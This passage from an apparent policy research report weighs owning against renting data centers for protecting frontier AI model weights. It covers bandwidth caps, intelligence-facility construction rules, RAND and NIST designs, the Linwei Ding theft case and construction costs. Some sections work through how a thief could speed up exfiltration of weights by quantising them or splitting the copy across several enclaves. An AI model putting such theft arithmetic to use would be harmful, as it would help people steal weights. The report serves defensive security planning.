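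| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.6 days | 3.1 million tokens per second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 46 days | 310,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 463 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 12.7 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

At one megabit per second, stealing a five-terabyte model would take 463 days, and by then the lab would probably have a better model. The same link could carry the output of about 625 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each. That may be enough for a small research group, but a lab that has automated its research could want many thousands of agents.

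The lab can reduce the bandwidth it needs by doing more of the work inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only a plan for a less capable model to follow. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a similar arrangement where the strongest model sends very short answers to a weaker one that writes the full text. Text also compresses much better than weights do, so a lab that compresses its output can set a lower cap.

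A thief could cut the 463 days to 116 by storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16, which would make the model somewhat less accurate. If ten enclaves held the same model, a thief who had broken into all of them could also take a different tenth from each. Together, the two methods would reduce the time to about 12 days. A lab with several enclaves should therefore set the enclaves' caps so that their total is low enough. But a thief who could use only a tenth of each link without attracting attention would need ten times as long.

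The cap is much less useful for a model that serves the public. A service that sends a million tokens per second needs 32 megabits per second without compression. A thief who took over that link could copy five terabytes in about two weeks.

The cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted disks for larger transfers, so the lab has to control who writes them, who holds the keys and who takes them through the door. Someone also has to ensure that no second cable bypasses the limiter. If an outside operator does all this, it could remove the protection without touching the lab's software.

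### Building to the rules for intelligence facilities

For the rooms themselves, Thiergart and colleagues adapt Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms where people handle especially sensitive intelligence. Under the directive, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), the head of an intelligence agency or a delegated official must accredit a SCIF before anyone uses it.

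The SL5 draft's Red Zones, the shielded rooms for the network's hardware, follow this model. They must also block sound and can't have windows unless safety codes require them. Sensors must cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards have 5 minutes to respond to an alarm if secret material is in the open, and 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. A cluster can't run inside such a container, so the 5-minute limit would probably apply, and a remote campus would need guards on site.

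A lab may not have to follow all of ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues would let it choose a set of rules based on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. They haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A lab could build an enclave inside a rented hall if a rack is enough, but would have to lease or own a whole building if the enclave requires one.

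ICD 705 doesn't specify who must own the building, and defence contractors rent sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, 2025), which advises both landlords and tenants, recommends that tenants check whether they need the landlord's consent to alter the room, settle who maintains it, and negotiate a right to leave if the building can't be upgraded. Organisations can also share a SCIF. Under *ICS 705 2*, the accreditation standard, a tenant in a shared facility accepts the sponsor's accreditation and normally pays for any changes it needs.

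So US intelligence agencies, which have at least as much reason as an AI lab to fear foreign spies, allow their secrets to be kept in rented buildings. But a SCIF may be just an office with a few computers. A large cluster needs more visits from technicians and far more power and cooling, so its landlord would have more reasons to enter and more equipment that affects the work.

### What a lab can't add later

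Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on requirements that take years to meet, such as special construction, secure chips and a trained security organisation. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. A lab that has no suitable rooms when it decides will almost certainly miss the six-month target, because a SCIF usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer to plan, build and accredit, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*. A private lab that certifies its own rooms would not have to wait for a government official but would still have to build them.

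According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), builders should agree on their security plans with the accrediting official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. The center warns that prefabricated rooms advertised as ready for accreditation may not be ready. Stolley notes that upgrading an old facility of this kind can cost more than rebuilding it, because the shielding has to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors.

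The rules may also change after a lab has built to them. In May 2026 the government withdrew a requirement for contractors to plan upgrades, but Cushman & Wakefield expect a revised standard that will also affect existing rooms. An owner can start rebuilding when it likes, while a tenant may need the landlord's permission first. Either would have to move the work elsewhere during the renovation.

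### RAND's design and the NIST draft

RAND's August 2026 design for highly secure inference data centers restricts what the site can do more than the SL5 draft does. It divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction. RAND recommends using formal methods to prove mathematically that the most important parts, and the protocols between parts, behave as specified.

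An inference site has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs at least one path in each direction. A data diode on the incoming path stops weights from leaving that way, but the outgoing path still needs a check or a cap on the data it carries. A proof about a chip's design can't show whether a factory built the chip correctly.

RAND's standard calls for engineering the whole system together, from the overall concept down to the circuits, and including only the features it needs. This requires control of the design from the start. Comer and Young similarly concluded in their work on securing an AI data center that adding controls to a general-purpose system brings limited benefits. Designing a site as RAND describes makes it inflexible, which is why RAND recommends such sites only for a few special uses.

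The July 2026 draft of NIST's SP 800-239 is less demanding. Guo and Tomlinson identify threats and suggest measures in six areas:

- protecting the gateway through which users and administrators connect
- monitoring and logging, including who uses each model and how
- checking every user, device and request, combined with secure hardware and confidential computing
- requiring a person to approve critical actions, such as releasing a model
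- letting jobs continue when hardware fails
- planning security and its verification from the beginning

An outside operator could do all of this. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" at shared sites among users who want privacy, model owners who want to protect their weights, and operators who fear malicious customers. They recommend confidential computing partly because it can keep data from the operator. They also say some high-security sites could limit how fast data enters and leaves, but give no figure.

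Guo and Tomlinson's draft is voluntary for private companies, and NIST took comments on it until September 25. They acknowledge that AI data centers still lack established security standards. More standards are being developed. NIST (2026) scheduled talks at a July workshop on a version of ICD 705 for AI data centers, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for the whole facility.

### Contract, design or daily control

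The table sorts the main requirements by the kind of control a lab needs to meet them.

| What the lab needs | Main requirements | How a lab without title can get it |
|---|---|---|
| A contract with the operator | Alarm response, access logs, vetted and escorted technicians, checks on subcontractors | Inspection rights, and no weights on site until it passes |
| A say in the design | Sealed and shielded rooms, enclave layout, data diodes, hardware for the bandwidth cap, security features in the accelerators | A lease signed before construction, and early talks with chip vendors |
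| Control of daily operation | Signing code, holding keys, running the bandwidth limiter, handling outgoing disks, approving entry to the halls | The lab's own staff working in a leased building |

Contracts work best for things the lab can check. An inspector can time the guards' response to a test alarm but may never find out that a technician entered without an escort, especially if the operator keeps the logs. Suing the operator after a theft also doesn't bring the weights back. A lab defending against the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop would be wise to move some requirements from the first row to the third.

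Such contracts already have a commercial model. SF Compute publishes numbered versions of its data center requirements, including physical security, and its contracts cite a particular version. It separately lists the administrative access it wants on a provider's machines. A lab could attach SL5 rules to a lease in the same way.

A lab could meet every requirement in the table without owning the data center, for example by leasing the building before construction and staffing it itself. A lab that buys a finished data center and hires another company to run it might meet only the requirements in the first row. Ownership does make it easier to rebuild when the rules change, and it removes the landlord's right to enter. A tenant can negotiate over both, but a landlord with other customers waiting may refuse.

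The standards don't address whether labs should own or rent their sites, so they aren't evidence that renting is equally safe. Thiergart and colleagues include no rule on who owns or operates the site, and they don't compare the options. They evidently expect some labs to use outside companies, since their working groups included security staff from colocation providers and they credit Fluidstack's security chief as a contributor. Guo and Tomlinson also recommend neither owning nor renting. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its review of existing standards to sites with one owner and one tenant, and left other ownership models for later work.

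### Could a lab copy the classified clouds?

The full SL5 standard, the strictest proposal for AI labs, will build on the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6 rules for commercial clouds that hold information classified as secret. Those rules were written for customers who use an outside operator.

The US government has relied on commercial cloud operators for classified work for more than a decade. In 2013 the CIA chose AWS to build a cloud for the intelligence agencies, under a contract reportedly worth $600 million, and AWS opened its first top-secret region the next year. Microsoft now runs secret and top-secret clouds too. Employees of these companies administer the machines, so the companies are part of the government's trusted computing base. The government makes them more trustworthy by vetting their staff, inspecting their sites and prosecuting people who leak.

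Nobody is publicly known to have stolen secrets by running one of these clouds, though the government might keep such a theft quiet. Clearances and state control have failed elsewhere. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor with administrator access, took a huge number of documents from the National Security Agency, which controlled its own buildings. The agency's director then announced a two-person rule for some administrator work and a plan to cut the number of administrators by about 90%. The agency had secured its buildings years earlier and was now trying to shrink its TCB by removing people's access.

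A private lab would struggle to copy the government's vetting. According to Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs, accrediting one requires a government sponsor, usually the agency that awarded the company a classified contract. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a lab can't have its commercial weights declared secret just by asking. A lab that sells a model to an intelligence agency can put that copy in a classified cloud, but if the commercial version uses the same weights, a thief can still steal them from an ordinary data center.

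Legal penalties are easier to match. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government can already bring 15 years in a US prison. Lying on the government's clearance form is also a federal crime, whereas someone who lies on a lab's version of the form usually risks only losing the job. The government also has more power over the operator, because a company that loses its security clearance can lose all its classified work, while a lab can threaten to cancel only its own contract.

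Inspection may be the biggest gap. Under the same accreditation standard, *ICS 705 2*, officials keep monitoring a SCIF after they approve it, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center may do its own assessments. Thiergart and colleagues would let a lab's chief security officer or site manager certify the building, but they are unsure how much assurance that provides. At a self-owned site, that person would be certifying a building that their own employer had paid for and wanted to open.

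A lab could hire an outside inspector and agree not to load any weights until the site passes. It could also invite government experts, but they would have no legal power to close the site. RAND concludes that some measures for protecting research ideas from the most capable states might need government support and years of preparation. The same is probably true of weights, whether the lab owns the building or rents it.

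## AI labs whose parent company owns the data centers

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are the closest existing examples of labs that own and run their own data centers, because their parent companies built many of the sites they use. The teams at Microsoft and Amazon that develop those companies' own models are in a similar position, as is xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have run data centers for many years, so their labs don't face the problems of a first-time operator.

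### What a shared parent removes

When Google DeepMind trains a model in a Google data center, no outside company administers the machines. Google has no reason to steal the model, because Google already owns it. There is also no contract between lab and operator, because DeepMind and Google's data center staff answer to the same management.

When a lab rents machines, both the lab and the cloud company have their own administrators. If the lab and the data center operator belong to the same company, a single team could do both jobs.

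In the earlier toy comparison of renting and owning, removing the outside operator lowered the yearly risk only from 5.8% to 4.9% when the number and reliability of administrators stayed the same.

A parent company's interests can still differ from its lab's. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had tried for years to win more independence from Google, partly because its founders didn't think one company should control powerful AI, and that the talks had failed. If the aim is to protect DeepMind's models from Google's management, Google is as much in the trusted computing base (TCB) as an outside cloud company would be.

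### In-house chips and servers

Google designs much of the hardware and software its labs run on. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of a former Google engineer describes Google's own accelerators (TPUs), the machines that hold them, a custom network card, and the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. Google bought its GPUs from another company but designed the machines that hold them. It still uses both kinds of chip, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025).

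A lab whose parent company owns the data centers can more easily get security features into its chips and servers. Google has its Titan security chip, and Microsoft announced in 2024 that all its new servers would include its own chip for storing encryption keys. Some of these companies also write their own management firmware. Outside companies are still involved, since Broadcom helps Google develop its TPUs and TSMC makes them.

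An independent lab that rents TPUs from Google gets the same chips as DeepMind, so it shares most of this benefit. But DeepMind has more influence over the next chip design and may hear about flaws sooner.

### What the companies promise about weights

The four large parent companies all published frameworks in February 2025 that cover the security of their most capable models. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind thinks the whole industry should adopt these levels as minimums, so they don't show how well Google protects its weights now.

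Amazon's framework relies on Nitro, a server design meant to keep AWS staff out of customers' data. Amazon also uses Nitro to train its own models. Meta promised to restrict high-risk models to a core research team and protect them against hacking and theft. For critical-risk models, it promised security only as far as technically feasible and commercially practicable. Microsoft promised to limit access to the weights of high-risk models and expected critical-risk models to require tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth.

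Meta and Microsoft see a need to restrict their own employees, which suggests that owning the data centers is not enough to protect the weights. The frameworks are also the companies' own promises, and they give outsiders little way to check how many people can access the weights today.

### A large workforce and outside customers

Alphabet, Google's parent, had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025, and Meta had about 79,000. Most of them have no access to model weights, but if even 1% of Alphabet's staff did, that would be 1,900 people. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the low tens. More teams also have a legitimate reason to work with a model when many of the company's products use it.

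Google has tools for limiting what any one of these people can do. Its security documentation describes Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that software has been reviewed before it runs in Google's data centers. An engineer therefore can't easily run an unreviewed program that copies data. The protection depends on trusting the reviewers and the people who can grant exceptions.

Meta is preparing a stronger restriction, but for users' data, not its model weights. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, Mark Zuckerberg promised a version of the Muse assistant in which "even Meta cannot see your content". If Meta applied similar protection to the weights, it could remove many of its own administrators from the TCB.

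Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent computing power in their data centers to outside customers. According to the indictment, Google Cloud leased part of Google's AI supercomputing sites to companies that trained their own models there. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet was expanding its data centers and chips to meet combined demand from Search, Gemini and Google Cloud. A malicious customer might try to break out of its own machines and attack the lab's. Google can reduce this risk by giving DeepMind separate machines, but DeepMind and the customers would probably still share a building, a management system and staff.

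### Leased buildings and rented computing

The parent companies increasingly lease their buildings. In *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, an article for a financial newsletter, Sean (2026) counted about $1.3 trillion in signed leases that had not started at Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle. These leases start when the landlord hands over the finished building.

Meta's total almost doubled in the six months to September 2026. It was $182.9 billion at the end of March, according to Meta's filing *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), and $279 billion at the end of June, according to btw.media. By the end of September it was $355.7 billion, according to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). Alphabet had $130.5 billion of such leases at the end of September, up 53% in three months, according to Sean's *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (2026).

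These totals cover up to 30 years of rent and include some spending on energy or network infrastructure. They don't measure how much of either lab's computing already happens in leased buildings, but they indicate that future models will depend on more landlords.

The effect on secrecy depends on who operates each site. Hyperion, Meta's huge campus in Louisiana, belongs to a joint venture owned 80% by funds that the investment firm Blue Owl manages and 20% by Meta. Meta leases the whole campus and manages its construction and the property, so Blue Owl's funds own most of the data center without running it. Meta also leases colocation space, where the landlord typically runs the power, cooling and outer doors while the tenant runs its own machines. As of 2024, Google added its own entry checks in such buildings. Meta combines colocation and other leases in one total, so outsiders can't tell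 how much space falls under each arrangement.

Alphabet may also end up with data centers that other companies planned. It has guaranteed $48 billion of rent for other companies' data centers, almost three times the amount at the end of 2025. If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet covers the rent and can take over the data halls, as it could in Hale County.

Renting computers weakens secrecy more than leasing buildings does, because an outside company can again be operating the machines. 金融界 reports that at the end of September Meta had $454.5 billion of purchase commitments it generally can't cancel, including cloud computing, electricity, and the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses. Meta separately agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud services over five years. If Meta puts its best models on rented machines without protection such as attestation, the cloud company's administrators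 may be able to read them, as they could an independent lab's.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that manages its AI supercomputers. According to the indictment, he began copying confidential documents into the Notes app on his work laptop in May 2022. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000 files.

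The files covered the design of Google's TPUs, GPU systems and network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The seven categories of trade secrets in the charges did not include model weights. While still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

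Google noticed him in December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted all his copies. Google didn't yet know about the first 1,000 files. Within weeks of signing, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer.

Three weeks after the interview, Google learned that Ding had appeared as a startup's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after they had begun. Camera footage showed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. Google found the main part of the theft only after learning about his startup, though The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned,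 theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft.

Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

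On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

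### What one theft can show

Ding's case shows that a company can own its data centers, design its own chips and still lose secrets to an employee using his ordinary access. It also weakens the argument that custom hardware is safer because attackers can't buy a copy to study. Someone with Ding's files would know a good deal about Google's machines, including the ones it rents to other labs.

The case is weaker evidence about data center ownership, because Ding worked from an office laptop on Google's corporate network, and a lab that rents all its computing also has laptops and a corporate network. Google could reconstruct the theft because it kept network, badge and camera records, and a renting lab can keep the same records for its offices.

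The Ding case is also weak evidence of how easily someone could steal weights. A thousand documents are much smaller than a frontier model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of those weights for months might not have delayed Ding at all.

One conviction also cannot give a reliable rate. If Ding were the only thief among 190,000 employees in five years, the yearly risk per person would be about 0.0001%, a thousandth of the 0.1% in the earlier examples. But most of those employees could not have reached his files, and nobody knows how many thieves Google has missed. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google still took 19 months to discover it, which suggests that a careful spy could go undetected for longer.

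### DeepMind and a tenant in the same data center

The table compares DeepMind with a hypothetical independent lab that rents TPUs in the same data center. The comparison is for ordinary cloud machines without attestation.

| Layer | Google DeepMind | Independent lab | Same machines or people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Google or its landlord | Google or its landlord | Yes |
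| Accelerators and servers | Google | Google | Same designs and operator |
| Firmware and management network | Google | Google | Yes |
| Host system | Google | Google; lab runs the virtual machines | Largely |
| Scheduling | Google | Google assigns machines; lab schedules its own jobs | Partly |
| Accounts and keys | Google | Lab manages its users; Google or the lab holds the keys | Partly |
| Guards and technicians | Google or its landlord | Google or its landlord | Yes |
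| Limits on Google's management | Internal rules | Contract and internal rules | No |

The two labs depend on nearly the same physical equipment and many of the same people. Ding's job was to improve GPU software for both Google and its cloud customers. A technician who could tap a cable carrying DeepMind's weights could probably also tap one carrying the tenant's.

DeepMind and a tenant lab in Google's data centers differ mainly in Google's motives and legitimate access. Google competes with the tenant, so it has a motive to read the tenant's weights that it lacks with DeepMind's. But Google's employees seldom have a legitimate reason to open the tenant's model, so a request should look suspicious. Many more of them may need to work with DeepMind's models, which makes a thief among them harder to spot. The tenant can also demand attested hardware to keep Google's administrators out, while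 DeepMind would have to persuade Google to lock out its own staff.

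## What ownership costs in money, time and capacity

An independent lab that wants as much control over its data centers as Google has over its own must raise tens of billions of dollars and, for a large site, usually wait years. Labs are so short of computing capacity that the delay may hurt them more than the construction expense.

### What a gigawatt costs

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for real estate and power infrastructure. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* gives the share of the cost that Bernstein, an investment research firm, assigned to each main component in late 2025. Applying those shares to the $41 billion gives a rough breakdown.

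| Part | Approximate cost | Who pays up front if the lab leases the building | Who pays up front if the lab rents the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $27 billion | Lab, or a chip-leasing company | Cloud company |
| Generators and turbines | $2.5 billion | Landlord | Cloud company or its landlord |
| Transformers | $2 billion | Landlord | Cloud company or its landlord |
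| Backup batteries and their electronics | $1.6 billion | Landlord | Cloud company or its landlord |
| Cooling | $1.6 billion | Landlord | Cloud company or its landlord |
| Land, shell, other plant and labour | $6 billion | Landlord | Cloud company or its landlord |

The last row is the least certain because Bernstein estimated that all mechanical and electrical equipment makes up close to a third of the total, which would leave very little for land and concrete.

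Estimates of the total cost change with the price of memory chips. In June 2026, Bernstein estimated that a gigawatt of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems would cost $47.3 billion, including $15 billion for the building and its plant, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. By October it had cut its estimate for one rack from $9.1 million to $7.52 million, mainly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) gives the new total as $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chip.

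These figures are also based on different measures of power. Bernstein counts all the power a site draws, of which the racks use about 78%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) counts only the servers' power and estimates $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. Per gigawatt of total site power, the $44 billion estimate falls to about $30 billion.

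A lab that leases the building avoids raising the $14 billion per gigawatt to build it, but doesn't save much in the long run. *AI Data Center Deals* describes a 15-year, $7 billion lease for 245 megawatts of computing at a site in Louisiana that Anthropic will use, which is about $1.9 million per megawatt a year. Epoch AI's cost model spreads the price of a building over its life at about 13% a year, including the cost of capital, so owning comes to $1.8 million per megawatt a year. The costs are so close that money is a poor reason to choose one over the other. A lab that leases the building can still staff the data halls itself and keep the landlord out.

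### Renting computers or owning them

The larger saving comes from owning the computers. Epoch AI estimates that a big American cloud company spends about $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run a one-gigawatt site full of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, including equipment, building, electricity, staff and the cost of capital. The annual cost is about $13 million per megawatt if the computers remain useful for only three years, and about $7 million if they last seven.

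Rental prices vary too. Anthropic will pay the neocloud Nscale $45 billion for 460 megawatts in West Virginia, according to *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026). The term is six years, according to *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (Channel Insider, 2026), so the rent is about $16.3 million per megawatt a year. For the Louisiana site, an analyst used long-term rates that companies have disclosed to estimate a rent of about $200 million a month for 245 megawatts, or $9.8 million per megawatt a year.

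An owner pays for idle machines, while someone who rents by the hour doesn't. Owning is cheaper only if the share of the time a lab uses the machines is greater than the hourly cost of owning them divided by the hourly rent.

| Useful life of the computers | Yearly cost of owning, per megawatt | Use rate at which owning wins, rent of $16.3 million | Use rate at which owning wins, rent of $9.8 million |
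|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $13 million | 80% | Never |
| Epoch AI's standard case | $8.5 million | 52% | 87% |
| Seven years | $7 million | 43% | 71% |

Epoch AI finds that large AI data centers typically average 60–80% of their full power. If power is a fair measure of use, owning costs less than Nscale's price in the standard case but more than the cheaper rent. The comparison is rough because the sites contain different chips and Nscale's 460 megawatts may include cooling. If that figure does include cooling, Nscale's price per megawatt of computing is even higher.

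Long contracts weaken the argument about idle time, because a lab that signs a six-year contract pays whether or not it uses the machines. The lab is then mostly paying for the right to leave when the contract ends, which is worth a lot if chips become outdated in three years but little if they last seven.

The estimated cost of ownership may also be too low for a lab, because Epoch AI assumes the borrowing costs of an established computer-services company, and a lab with weaker credit would pay more. *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026) reports that neoclouds build for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud sites. A lab could pay a neocloud's profit margin and still spend less than it would building its own site the conventional way.

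Even the largest companies now struggle to pay for everything they use. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will exceed $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, surpass their combined cash flow from operations.

### How long a large site takes

xAI's Colossus is the best-known build, but not a typical one. According to NVIDIA (2024), xAI and NVIDIA built its first halls, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, and training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Fortune (2024) reported in early September that xAI had chosen its Memphis site only in June, about three months earlier, so the 122 days probably include work from before the choice of site became public. xAI also didn't have to put up a building, because it started with a vacant Electrolux factory, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*.

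The table also includes figures from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) and Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Tent Cities Reveal the Desperate State of the Compute Wars*.

| Site | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first halls | Start of the build | 100,000 GPUs | 122 days |
| Colossus, expansion | 100,000 GPUs | About 200,000 GPUs | 92 days |
| Colossus 2 | Start of construction | 1 gigawatt | 12 months, as xAI projected in 2025 |
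| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Spring 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts in April 2026 | About 2 years |
| Meta's Prometheus, Ohio | Start of construction | First five buildings | 2–3 years |
| Stargate, Port Washington, Wisconsin | Early 2026 | 1.3 gigawatts in late 2028 | Nearly 3 years, projected |
| Stargate, Milam County, Texas | Summer 2025 | 1.2 gigawatts in late 2028 | Just over 3 years, projected |

Most of these times leave out the search for a site. Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show construction, by which time the developer has already found land and power. It also assumes that fitting out the halls and installing racks and networks takes about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. A determined company can shorten part of that period, as xAI did when it went from first rack to training in 19 days.

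Getting equipment and approvals usually delays a project longer than construction does. The Information reports waits for gas turbines, grid connections and local approval, as well as trouble installing water cooling and getting new chips to work. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and buyers have waited years for them. Bernstein's analysts warned in June that a shortage of the type of memory that server processors use might also limit expansion.

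Local opposition is also growing. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Stargate site in Michigan. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the incoming governor of Texas has promised to pause new approvals. Owning the site makes none of this easier for a lab, and a first-time developer starts with fewer permits, turbine orders and utility contacts than the companies it would otherwise rent from.

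Some shortcuts that speed up construction weaken security. According to Fast Company, Meta put GPU clusters at Prometheus in weatherproof tents because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't want the company to spend four years on concrete buildings. The tents have fabric walls on an aluminium frame, which would do little to stop an intruder from cutting through or a spy from picking up radio signals from the equipment. Colossus also couldn't have been built in 122 days if it had to meet the rules for intelligence facilities, which usually take a year or more to satisfy.

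### What a month is worth

In October 2026, The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* explained why Anthropic was pressing its partners to build faster. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the figures for the Louisiana campus, which will draw 330 megawatts to deliver 245 megawatts of usable computing. Opening it one month early could bring Anthropic an extra $1.3 billion or more in revenue, against about $200 million in chip rent. That is about $64 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt of usable computing, less than the $100 billion that Holbrook and colleagues estimated.

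The Louisiana estimate assumes that every chip serves paying customers, which is far from how Anthropic uses its computing. The company's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion comes to $68 billion a year. Parekh cites a projection that its capacity will grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 gigawatts in 2026. If three to five gigawatts were running that quarter, each gigawatt earned $14 billion to $23 billion a year, or about a fifth to just over a third of the estimate.

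Training probably accounts for most of the gap. Anthropic projected that it would spend more than twice as much on training this year as on serving models. If a third of a site serves customers, the $64 billion becomes $21 billion, which fits the company-wide figures well. Training also has value, but that value comes later and nobody can put a monthly price on it.

Labs' behaviour suggests they take the higher numbers seriously. One energy analyst calculated that a frontier lab could pay $12,791 per megawatt-hour for electricity, compared with a usual wholesale price of about $50, and still earn a return on serving models. A lab in that position will accept an expensive generator and may also accept an operator it would rather not have to trust.

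### Many small sites

Labs have also begun looking for capacity that is ready now. CNBC reported on September 18, 2026 that Anthropic had inquired about sites of 20 to 30 megawatts in Britain and the Nordic countries, and that OpenAI was also looking in the Nordic countries. *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心* (李) reports that both were also in talks in the United States. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) presents the small sites as a stopgap while the gigawatt projects lag.

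Jabez Tan of Structure Research said that a few megawatts at a site that already has power are often easier to get than a large block elsewhere. Small sites suit serving finished models, because separate clusters can answer separate requests. Training is harder to split across sites. Lorica describes one company that got good results training a model of about 32 billion parameters across American and Asian clusters, and an experiment in which training across three supercomputers produced a worse model than training in one place.

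Small sites still face some delays. In a simulation of San Francisco, two AI sites totalling 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. Lorica cites an analysis of 55 utility pricing plans, half of which set the threshold for a large customer at 25 megawatts or less.

Forty 25-megawatt sites are much less secure than one gigawatt campus. Each site needs its own doors, guards, alarm response and management network, as well as a complete copy of the model. Bernstein's memory prices imply that a single Vera Rubin rack contains about 20 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough for several copies of a five-terabyte model, and a 25-megawatt site would have nearly 90 racks. A thief could therefore steal the full weights from whichever of the forty sites is worst guarded.

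Staffing rules make running forty sites expensive. The SL5 draft requires a minimum of about nine employees per Red Zone, so forty sites with one zone each would need about 360. A single campus might manage with 100. Under the earlier assumption that each person has a 0.1% yearly risk of being compromised, the chance that at least one employee is compromised in a given year is 9.5% at the single campus and 30% across the forty sites. The lab would also have to vet people under several countries' laws.

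Sites that already have power usually have a landlord, and often other tenants. A lab that wants 25 megawatts by next quarter has little leverage to demand new walls or control over who enters the building. Attested hardware helps, since these sites would mostly serve finished models. But the cheap physical attacks on it require time alone with a server, which is easier to get in a shared building with few staff at night.

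### The price of security

The published cost models include little about security. Epoch AI's model covers water, taxes, fibre and substations but not shielding, vetting or escorts. Bernstein treats staff costs as negligible and thinks even the largest data centers need only eight to ten employees, which is hard to reconcile with the 800 permanent jobs Anthropic expected at its Fluidstack sites. The costs below are therefore assumptions, chosen to be easy to change.

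- **Construction.** Suppose that shielded rooms, supervised builders and inspected materials add 25% to the $14 billion for the building and plant, or $3.5 billion.
- **Staff.** Suppose that 800 people each cost an extra $100,000 a year in vetting, higher pay and time spent escorting others. That is $80 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of running the site.
- **Repairs.** If technicians enter the halls only once a week, as in the earlier example, up to about 1% of servers would be waiting for repair. At $8.5 billion a year for the whole site, that wastes up to $85 million.

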